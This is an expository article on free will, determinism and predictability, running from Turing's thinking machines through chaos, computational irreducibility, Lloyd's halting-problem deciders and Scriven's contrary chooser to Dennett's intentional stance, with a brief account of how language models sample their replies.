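# Free will, determinism and predictability in machine and human minds

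## Determined, random, adaptive and predictable: four different things

Free will is the control people commonly believe they have over their actions, which allows them to choose between several courses and deserve praise or blame for the choice. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people could have free will if determinism were true. Computers extended the argument to machines, because engineers build them so that each step follows from the one before. The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the question in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He said that behaving like a brain seems to require free will, whereas a programmed computer is "completely determined".

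The puzzle grew out of Turing's case for calling computers brains. A digital computer is universal, by which he meant that with the right program it can replace any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If brains are machines of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing pointed out that this argument assumes a brain's behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such a prediction even in theory.

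Turing saw two possibilities for human beings. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour shows it. If the second is true, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be a "mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two. In either case, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, and he described two devices that would create that appearance.

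One device is to make the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. People usually call this a truly random element, but Turing allowed that the wheel and the radium might be predictable by some method that nobody has yet. The other is to build a machine that follows fixed rules but looks random to anyone who does not know its construction. In a 1948 report, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes, Turing suggested using the digits of π. A machine that uses them to make each choice is fully determined, but an onlooker would think it was choosing at random.

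In 1950 Turing noted that people sometimes credit computers that have a random element with free will, a phrase he would not use himself. Proudfoot suggests that he avoided it because a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped somewhere else. Some scholars nevertheless take Turing to have found room for freedom in an undetermined or unpredictable mind. Proudfoot replies that the π machine would then have been useless to him, and argues that for Turing, whether a thing has free will depends partly on how observers respond to it. Her objection is good, but her own proposal goes further than Turing's talk does. He strictly required only that the machine *appear* free, which also fits the philosopher Jack Copeland's more modest reading that the π machine is simply a convincing imitation.

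### Six words that people run together

A system is *determined*, or deterministic, when its full present state and inputs allow only one next state, and *undetermined* when they allow more than one. A combination lock is determined because the position of its wheels and the pull on its shackle settle whether it opens. Radioactive decay is undetermined on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. Many household smoke alarms contain americium, a radioactive metal, and on this reading nothing about an americium atom fixes when it will decay.

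An observer cannot tell whether a system is determined or random just by watching it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, held that no data could ever decide between determinism and indeterminism, and he called the choice between them "transcendental". That is a strong claim about all of physics. For Turing's two machines, a weaker claim is enough: someone who had only the printouts, and did not think to check them against π, could not tell which machine contained the radium.

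Statisticians call a series of outcomes *random* when each outcome has a definite probability and earlier outcomes don't help predict the next. Lottery balls tumbling in a drum are random in this sense, although ordinary mechanics governs every collision and may well determine the result. A random process can therefore be determined. Whether an undetermined process must be random is more contentious. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a transcript of a class by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a questioner insists that every event is either determined or has a probability distribution over its outcomes. Aaronson disagrees, arguing that a system might have several permitted next states with no probabilities attached to them. Uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

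The philosopher Robert Nozick, in a passage quoted by Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, used uranium to argue that an action can be undetermined without being up to the person who does it. An atom of uranium decays at an undetermined moment, and if human actions were like that, he argued, their being undetermined would give no basis for responsibility or punishment. Calude and colleagues dispute his conclusion about random acts. In their view, whether an agent's choices are random and whether she is free to make them are independent questions, so finding randomness would not show that she is free or that she is not.

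Unlike the earlier terms, *predictable* does not describe a system alone. It also depends on who is predicting, what information they have, how much time they have, and how detailed the prediction must be. A commuter who has ridden the 8.15 bus for years can say that it will come before 8.25, but not at which second. A visitor without a timetable can say less. A dispatcher who sees the bus on a screen can do better than both, provided he finishes his calculation before the bus arrives. We can't say whether the bus is predictable until we specify these conditions, and the same applies to the common remark that human beings are unpredictable.

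Turing recognised that prediction depends on the predictor's resources. He said in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that to imitate a brain by calculating what it would do, a computer would need enough speed and enough storage, probably at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester Computer, one of the few machines then in operation. In 1950 he admitted that machines often surprised him, even though they were determined, because he worked out what to expect of them hurriedly and carelessly. Prediction can also fail for other reasons. Chaos magnifies even the smallest measurement error, and some questions about what a program will do are undecidable, meaning that no general method answers them all.

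A system is *adaptive*, or context-sensitive, when what it does depends on its circumstances in a way that serves its goals. A driver who finds the bridge closed and takes the next crossing is adaptive. Anyone who knows where she is going and that the bridge is closed can also easily predict what she will do. Ordinary speech obscures this because people treat "flexible" and "mechanical" as opposites. Turing remarked in 1947 that "acting like a machine" had come to mean a lack of adaptability. But a thermostat is a machine, and it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It is useful because its behavior varies with the temperature, and anyone with a thermometer can predict that variation.

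The last of the six is *incomprehensible*. A process is incomprehensible to a person who cannot follow how its causes produce its results. In Turing's example, a gardener who plants a seed can predict that it will grow without understanding germination. By contrast, anyone can understand how a lottery drum works, but nobody can predict the winning numbers. Turing used the seed to answer Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that programmers can give orders without knowing where they will lead. When the orders led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

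### What computer scientists mean by "nondeterministic"

Computer scientists call a machine nondeterministic when its rules permit several next steps from the same situation. The term describes what the rules allow, but its definition sounds like that of an undetermined system, so readers outside the field often think it refers to chance, or even freedom.

*Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2022) recounts that Turing described "choice machines" in the paper that introduced his abstract computing machines. A choice machine's configuration only partly determines its next move. When the machine reaches an ambiguous configuration, it waits for an external operator to make an arbitrary choice. Turing then set these machines aside and worked with deterministic ones.

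The modern notion of nondeterminism comes from Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959). A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a tape one symbol at a time and answers yes or no at the end. Rabin and Scott allowed several possible next states at each step, and counted a tape as accepted if at least one sequence of permitted moves ends in a "yes" state, even if others fail. They stated that the result is "not a probabilistic machine".

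Suppose that an automaton has to accept exactly those tapes of 0s and 1s on which the third symbol from the end is a 1. When it reads a 1, nothing on the tape marks how many symbols remain. A nondeterministic automaton needs only four states. It starts in a waiting state, and whenever it reads a 1 there, the rules permit it either to keep waiting or to start counting off two more symbols. If the tape has a 1 in the right place, one of the permitted sequences finishes its count exactly at the end, and the automaton accepts. A deterministic automaton needs eight states, because it has to keep a record of the last three symbols. Rabin and Scott proved that a deterministic equivalent always exists. Their construction follows every permitted path at once by tracking the set of all states the original could have reached, so the deterministic version may need exponentially more states. Neither kind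 of automaton involves chance, so a given tape gets the same verdict every time.

Programs on real computers can also be nondeterministic in another sense. *Teaching Nondeterminism Through Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a "don't care" kind, common where several processes run side by side. A programmer may require that two values both be in storage before the screen shows them, but leave open which goes in first, since either order is equally good. When the program runs, something settles the order, perhaps a tiny difference in timing, and that may itself be fully determined. The entry *nondeterministic computation* in nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, adds the case in which an outcome depends on facts that the programmer leaves unspecified and that become available only when the program runs.

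Apt and Olderog retell an example from the computer scientist Robin Milner that shows how nondeterminism differs from freedom. Two vending machines sell tea and coffee. After the customer inserts a coin, the deterministic machine offers her both drinks. The nondeterministic machine moves, out of her sight, into one of two states, and offers only tea in one and only coffee in the other. Both machines permit the same two sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee, but only the deterministic machine lets the customer choose between them.

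### Three people and an umbrella

The difference between adapting to circumstances and being unpredictable can be measured. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one day's weather doesn't affect the next. Each morning, three neighbours leave for work with or without an umbrella. The first takes one when it rains and leaves it at home when it doesn't. The second ignores the weather and flips a coin. The third follows the weather but gets it wrong on one day in ten, whether it is wet or dry.

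The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If an action A can take several values a, with probabilities p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries one bit; an action that is certain carries none. To find the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the circumstances C, one calculates the entropy separately for each circumstance c and averages the results, weighting each by how often c occurs:

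H(A|C) = Σ p(c) H(A|C = c).

This second quantity is the *conditional entropy*, and it gives an exact meaning to the *residual unpredictability* of an action. All three neighbours carry an umbrella on half of all days, so H(A) is 1 bit for each of them, but their conditional entropies differ. The first always takes the umbrella on rainy days and always leaves it on dry days, so the conditional entropy is 0 bits. The second is equally likely to take it or leave it whatever the weather, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit. The third's choices split 90 to 10 on every kind of day, so the conditional entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

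| Neighbour | Umbrella on wet days | Umbrella on dry days | Uncertainty without the weather | Uncertainty for someone who knows the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weather | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follows the weather, slips one day in ten | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | about 0.47 bits |

Now put an observer in a room without windows, with a camera that shows only one neighbour's front hall, and do not tell her whose it is. She sees a patternless run of umbrella and no umbrella. However long she watches, she cannot tell which of the three she has in view, and her guesses about tomorrow will be right half the time whichever it is. Give her a window, and she can guess the first neighbour every time and the third nine times in ten, while for the second she does no better than before. Her mistake, if she had called the first neighbour unpredictable,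 would have been to take a circumstance that she could not see for a lack of order in the person. This is how adaptiveness comes to pass for unpredictability, and the more circumstances a creature or a program responds to, the easier the mistake becomes. (If the weather came in spells, the observer would notice runs of umbrella days and might begin to suspect that something outside was driving them.)

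A fourth neighbour, who takes the umbrella only when it is dry, has the same two entropies as the first, 1 and 0, but gets wet whenever it rains. So a conditional entropy of zero shows that someone who knows the weather can be certain of the action, but not that the action serves any goal. A fifth, who carries an umbrella every day, has entropies of 0 and 0, which makes him the most predictable of all even though he does not adapt.

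A high conditional entropy also doesn't show that anything is undetermined. Suppose the second neighbour replaces her coin with successive digits of π, taking the umbrella when the digit is odd. Someone who knows only the weather can predict her no better than before. Someone who also knows which digit she has reached can predict her without error, so including the digit among the circumstances lowers her conditional entropy from 1 to 0. Turing proposed something similar for machines that learn. In a paper from about 1951, which Proudfoot quotes, he recommended giving each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices, so that its experiences alone would not determine its behaviour. The experiences and the tape together would determine it, as long as the machine had no other source of chance. Residual unpredictability always depends on which circumstances are included, and adding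 more can lower it but never raise it.

Turing wrote in 1948 that one man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

### Three views of free will, and language models

*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist in a determined world. Compatibilists think whether an action is free depends on how it comes about, for example whether it comes from the person's own reasons or from a threat or compulsion. *Libertarianism*, which is unrelated here to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires some choices to be undetermined. Most libertarians think a free person could sometimes have chosen differently even if the entire past had been the same. *Free-will scepticism* is the view that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame. Many sceptics think determinism would rule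 out this kind of free will and chance would not restore it, so their view depends little on whether physics turns out to be deterministic.

None of these definitions mentions what an observer can predict. The libertarian definition comes closest, because it requires more than one possible next state. But the observer in the windowless room could not predict a neighbour whose behaviour depended only on the weather, and that kind of failure is not evidence that more than one next state was possible.

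Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the machines that now raise Turing's puzzle most often. A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Engineers make the model by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its probabilities fit a huge body of writing, and then train it further to give useful answers. To produce a reply, the system normally draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, and at zero the system always takes the most likely one.

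The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. In terms of the umbrella example, some entropy remains even for a user who knows the prompt. But most systems get the random numbers for the draw from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed arithmetical procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt, the seed and hardware that repeated the arithmetic exactly could work out the reply in advance. Turing proposed using the digits of π for the same purpose.

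## Proofs that a determined system can be unpredictable

A determined system can still be unpredictable to some predictors. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that an intelligence that knew the position and velocity of every particle in the universe could calculate everything that would ever happen. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have since found several ways such a calculation can fail even when chance plays no part in the system. Each stops a particular kind of predictor, and a predictor with other resources may still succeed.

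### What an observer can learn from outside

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He replied that laws of behaviour might exist even if scientists searched and found none. His example was a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs, even in a thousand years, to predict the output for an untried number.

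At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years would produce about 16 billion replies. There are 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen figures, so the observer would have seen the answers to roughly one in 600,000 of them. Her main problem, though, is the computation needed to find the program, rather than a shortage of information. If Turing's units were binary digits, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs could fit in the space, and each reply would rule out nearly all of those that remained. About twenty replies could be enough to narrow the field to a few. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, and no computer could try that many programs. Turing, who had the program, could predict any reply by running a copy.

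He offered a challenge rather than a proof, and cryptographers are still in much the same position. They design ciphers whose output looks patternless to anyone without the key, but nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use can't be broken quickly.

### Chaos

Even a predictor that knows exactly how a system works can fail if it can only measure the system's state approximately, because small errors can grow. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought digital computers largely avoid this problem because they jump between clearly separate states, so a slight disturbance in a voltage normally doesn't change the next step.

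The logistic map is a simple rule that shows how quickly a small error can grow. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average. If a forecaster's measurement is off by 10⁻¹⁰, then after 33 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, which makes it nearly as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. Reducing the initial error to 10⁻²⁰ extends the forecast by only another 33 steps.

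The doubling comes from a piece of school trigonometry. If x = sin²θ, then

4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step doubles the angle θ, and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). There is therefore a formula that leads straight to step n. It doesn't rescue the forecaster, because any error in θ is multiplied by 2ⁿ as well. Chaos stops predictors whose measurements are inexact. It does not stop a programmer who chose the starting number and can run the same calculation again.

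Chaos also doesn't prevent less detailed predictions. From almost every starting value, a third of the numbers in a long run of the logistic map fall below 1/4, although someone who knows the starting value only approximately can't predict which of the numbers far into the run will do so. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where the motion of each of about 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A caretaker can still predict the room's temperature after lunch.

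### Systems with no shortcut

Even a predictor who knows the rule and the exact starting state may have to work through every step to learn the outcome. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such systems computationally irreducible and conjectured that most systems are like this. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the informal intuition that no formula yields the state at step n directly.

Wolfram studied the question with elementary cellular automata, each of which is a row of black or white cells. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new colour that depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Starting from a single black cell, applying the rule row by row takes about a million cell updates to reach the thousandth row.

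For some rules this work is unnecessary. Under rule 158, every row consists of a short pattern that repeats, so anyone who knows the pattern can write down the thousandth row without the 999 before it. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) say that rule 30 has no such apparent pattern, and they set out to define precisely what it means to have no shortcut.

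Zwirn and Delahaye call a system irreducible if every program that can compute its nth state for any n must produce, in order, data from which a single quick procedure could recover each of the earlier states. "Quick" means that the recovery takes negligible time compared with an average step of the most efficient simulation. They do not require the program to pass through exactly the same states as the system, which would be too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one at the end, and this would save no work.

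They then prove that no program can compute an irreducible system's state significantly faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation. By the definition, any program that seems to do so produces data from which each earlier state can quickly be recovered. Adding the recovery procedure, so that the program prints each state as it goes, turns it into a step-by-step simulation that takes hardly any longer than the original program. This simulation can't be faster than the most efficient one, so the original program can't be significantly faster either.

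The theorem compares numbers of steps and ignores constant factors, so a computer a thousand times faster than the system could still run a copy of it and get the answer first. Zwirn and Delahaye also left open whether any particular system meets their definition, so the theorem can't yet be applied to one. Their candidates include rules 30 and 110, the sequence of prime numbers, and the logistic map for starting values with a limited number of digits.

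The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible system might be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. Coarsening the picture and then running the new rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then coarsening. They found one for 240 of the 256 original rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If each coarse cell stands for three cells, and is black only when all three are black, the coarse picture follows the very simple rule 128.

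The result for rule 110 is weaker than a reader would expect from the headline number. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard this rule as irreducible because it can carry out any computation, though this is not enough to prove irreducibility under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition. One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions records only whether a block of five cells reads 01010, a combination that the rule never produces after the first row. The forecast "no" is then always right but gives no information. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that they could not simplify, and they did not know whether more computing power would have helped. So a system that is unpredictable in detail may be predictable in outline, but somebody has to find an outline that is both predictable and worth knowing.

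### The halting problem and Lloyd's deciders

All the predictors so far would have succeeded with enough time and exact information. In the 1930s Turing found a limit that no amount of time removes. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop.

Suppose such a method existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the method to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, the method has to predict whether the contrary program itself will stop on that input, and the contrary program then does the opposite. The prediction is wrong either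 way, so no such method can exist.

This is a limit on general methods, and it may not affect a predictor who cares about only one program. A program consisting of the instruction "stop" will obviously stop. Real computers also have finite memories, so without new input they must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat themselves forever. In principle, then, one can find out whether a program stops by waiting. But Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

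Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer at MIT, applied these ideas to free will in *A Turing test for free will* (2012). He defined a decider as anything that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it, and gives an answer, which for simplicity he limited to yes or no. He assumed that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. By the halting problem, no general method can then tell, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be.

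Lloyd recognised that this proof relies on unlimited time and memory, so he added a version with a deadline. If a decider has not answered within a set number of steps, T, her decision counts as a no. Her decision is then always computable, because a predictor can simulate her for T steps and see what she answers. Lloyd asked whether some general method could always predict her decision within T steps.

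To see why not, we can number the deciders and the questions and write all the answers in a table. The table below shows a small corner of one, with invented answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Contrary decider | no | no | yes |

The contrary decider takes the answers on the diagonal, in bold, and reverses them. If f(d, k) is the answer of decider d to question k, then g(k) = NOT f(k, k). If a general method could work out every f(d, k) within the deadline, the contrary decider could use it and still answer in time, because reversing an answer takes almost no work. She would then be one of the numbered deciders, with her own row in the full table. But her answer to the question with her own number would have to be the opposite of itself. This is impossible,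 so any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. The argument adapts a theorem that the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

Lloyd applied the same reasoning to a decider who can simulate herself and other deciders. He concluded that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", because such a decider will sometimes take longer to answer a question about her own decision than to make the decision.

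Lloyd also claimed that anyone who wants to predict a person's decisions must on average do at least as much computation as the person does. The proof doesn't establish that, because it only shows that every general method takes too long on *some* decisions, and those may be peculiar ones like the contrary decider's. Lloyd himself supplied a good counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would, and she could predict it from his previous lunches without simulating his deliberations.

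Lloyd's theorem is about the number of computational steps a prediction takes, not the time, so it doesn't rule out a faster machine predicting a decision before the person reaches it. Lloyd imagined a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain itself works and shows her the decision in advance. He thought she would find this demoralising.

### A test to take in private

Lloyd proposed a four-question test that a decider gives itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions? In Lloyd's view, a decider that truthfully answers yes, yes, yes and no is likely to believe that it has free will. He did not claim that passing the test would make a decider free or conscious.

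A thermostat counts as a decider because it takes in the temperature and turns the furnace on or off. But it fails the test because it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot simulate anything, including itself. A smartphone's operating system does better. It decides which programs run and how much memory to allocate to each one and to itself. If someone keeps adding memory when it runs short, the phone can carry out any computation, so it could simulate other deciders. Programmers could also make it answer questions about its own operations, but it would often have to run its scheduling procedure to find out what the procedure would decide.

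The test has two weaknesses. First, the theorem rules out predicting *all* of one's decisions, but most people can honestly say what they will have for breakfast. An honest answer to the fourth question would therefore usually be "many of them", yet Lloyd maintained that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. Second, as Lloyd acknowledged, an engineer could wire a very simple device to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. A chatbot's answers are not much better as evidence, because it has learned from a great deal of writing by people who describe themselves as free. Researchers learn more by measuring how well a language model predicts its own replies.

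### Telling someone what she will do

A predictor faces a new difficulty when the person she is predicting can find out the forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven based a proof on this in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he takes. The chooser has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before he must act. If it implies that he will turn left, he turns right. The information therefore either contains an error or implies nothing about which way he will turn. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work it out himself.

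Scriven thought that something causes the chooser's decision and that scientists could in principle explain it afterwards, even though they could not have inferred it beforehand. He did not conclude that determinism is false. He added that a programmer could easily give a computer the same contrary motive.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identified a hidden assumption in the proof. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, while the chooser has to work out what the predictor will forecast. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could do enough calculation at the same time, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this.

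To see how the assumption can fail, suppose that simulating someone takes ten per cent more calculation than that person does. If the chooser can do 100 units, the predictor needs 110. But the chooser would need 121 units to duplicate the predictor's 110, so they can never both have enough. For every predictor there could be a chooser with enough computing power to escape, and for every chooser there could be a predictor with enough to succeed. Scriven needed a single chooser whom no predictor could beat, and his argument does not provide one.

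A predictor that has to reveal its forecast can fail even if it has unlimited knowledge and calculates infinitely fast. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a predictor that writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time before another system acts. The system reads the slip and does the opposite, which takes almost no calculation. If P is the prediction and A the action, the predictor succeeds only when P = A, but the system ensures that A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which is impossible.

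A lamp can be fitted with a sensor and a simple circuit so that it stays off when somebody presses a button marked "it will light" and comes on when somebody presses "it will stay off". The lamp is determined, and an electrician could explain it in a minute, but nobody can use the buttons to predict correctly what it will do. Scriven offered to demonstrate his own freedom with a test that the lamp would also pass. An observer would repeatedly announce which way Scriven was about to turn his head, and each time he would turn it the other way.

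The person at the buttons can still know what the lamp will do. If she has decided to press "it will light", she knows that the lamp will stay off, and she could correctly write that in a sealed envelope. Rummens and Cuypers accept a similar point. If a predictor always writes 0 when it finds no solution, it may know that the action will be 1, but it cannot write 1 without making that false. They conclude that no predictor *inside* a determined universe can foretell everything in it, because its predictions are physical events with effects of their own. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions had no effects there, could foretell everything. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox shows anything about whether determined systems are predictable. The lamp example supports him to the extent that the predictor can know what will happen,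 even though she cannot announce it with the buttons without making it false.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay had found in 1960 that the problem arises even when the person isn't trying to defy the forecast. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and works out from it what she will choose. Her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, so if she came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer fit the description. The forecast may be correct as long as she hasn't heard it, but she has no reason to think it must come true whether or not she believes it. MacKay called this the "logical indeterminacy" of a free choice. The phrase can mislead, since her brain may still be fully determined.

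The scientist might try to allow for the effect of the announcement by publishing a forecast that will be correct once people believe it. The economist Herbert Simon showed that this often works for elections. Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster forecasts for a candidate, and f(p) the share that the candidate gets after voters have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p.

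If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the vote, at least one such forecast always exists. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative when p = 0, because no candidate can receive less than nothing, and it cannot be positive when p = 1, because no candidate can receive more than the whole vote. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For example, suppose that some voters like to help the underdog, and f(p) = 0.7 − 0.3p. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 52%, but a forecast of about 53.8% is correct.

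Scriven replied that public opinion may jump. For example, a candidate might get 55% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or less, but 45% if it is higher, because some supporters stay at home once they expect him to win. No published forecast could then be right. Simon's result doesn't apply to the lamp either, because the lamp also jumps, from on to off. If it instead lit up with probability 1 − p when forecast to light with probability p, a forecast of 50% would be accurate but not very useful.

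Scriven held that a contrary person can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as any others. If someone predicts that he will choose an option r per cent of the time, he can choose it (100 − r) per cent of the time. Scriven overlooked the case where r is 50, in which this strategy makes the forecast true.

### What follows for free will

Lloyd thought people on both sides could use his results. Compatibilists could base a central feature of free will on them, namely that a person doesn't know what she will decide until she has decided. Those who think determinism rules out free will could use them to explain why people feel free when they are not. This explanation is reasonable if people often cannot foresee their own choices, but the theorem guarantees only that they cannot foresee every one.

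The proofs cannot show that people make the undetermined choices libertarians need, because they work even if a system has only one possible next state at each step. Libertarians have to look elsewhere for support, such as to quantum chance or the macro-level possibilities that the philosopher Christian List describes.

Compatibilists judge whether an action is free by how it comes about, and being hard to predict is neither necessary nor sufficient. Lloyd's wife could foresee his order, but most compatibilists would call it a free choice because he read the menu, chose the dish he liked, and could have had something else if he had wanted to. The lamp makes every announced forecast false, but nobody would call it free.

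In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) sees some value in being able to resist a forecast. If somebody who knows all the laws of physics tells you what you are about to do, you can adopt a policy of doing something else, and it is hard to see what would stop you. Rummens and Cuypers similarly suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. This describes people better than the lamp, because a person can consider whether to go along with a forecast, while the lamp reverses every one. That ability makes a person adaptive, though someone who knew her reasons might still predict what she would do.

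The proofs undermine one argument for fatalism, which says that if determinism is true, a person's choice is already settled, so a well-informed adviser could tell her what it will be and she could do nothing about it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another serious accident, starts to drive more carefully, and doesn't have one. His new caution may have been determined too, but the forecast was one of its causes.

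## Predicting by goals when the steps cannot be foreseen

People constantly predict each other the way Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch. They know what someone wants, so they can tell where he will end up without knowing how he will get there.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* finds out what the thing consists of and what forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. Laplace imagined doing this for the entire universe, and a cook does it when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Anyone who looks at an alarm clock can say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or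 a battery. To predict what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium, they have to go back to physics.

Taking the *intentional stance* means treating something as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. In one of Dennett's examples, a chess computer doesn't take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would eventually lead to losing a rook. An opponent can predict this without having seen any of the program.

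The intentional stance is often the only practical strategy for predicting the behaviour of people, animals and computers. Dennett excluded objects such as a lectern. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But everyone already knew that it would not move, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power.

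This reply led to an objection that Nozick had raised. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth would not need the intentional stance to predict people, any more than people need it to predict a lectern. Whether somebody has beliefs would then seem to depend on who is looking at her.

Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, or even another broker's, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a person who overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop in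 the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the whole journey, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. He can't understand how the person made the prediction without knowing about the junction.

The pattern does seem to be objective, since it is a fact about the market that any of those movements would have placed the order. Dennett also claimed that the pattern can be described only from the intentional stance, which is less certain. A Martian with enough time could calculate the effects of thousands of slightly different finger movements and notice that the market responded identically each time. Dennett might reply that a Martian who sorts movements by what they order is already using the intentional stance.

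Predicting a broker's actions from physics is compatible with predicting them from his beliefs and goals, an approach called the intentional stance. Even if physics determines every movement of his fingers, he may still have ordered shares because he expected the price to rise. Christian List draws on the intentional stance in his account of free will.

### Forecasting a chess game without knowing the moves

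Forecasts from the intentional stance are usually coarse. Dennett conceded that nobody can use it to predict a politician's exact words, though we may be confident that the politician will side with the unions against his party. In chess, he noted, a player usually has many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are worth considering.

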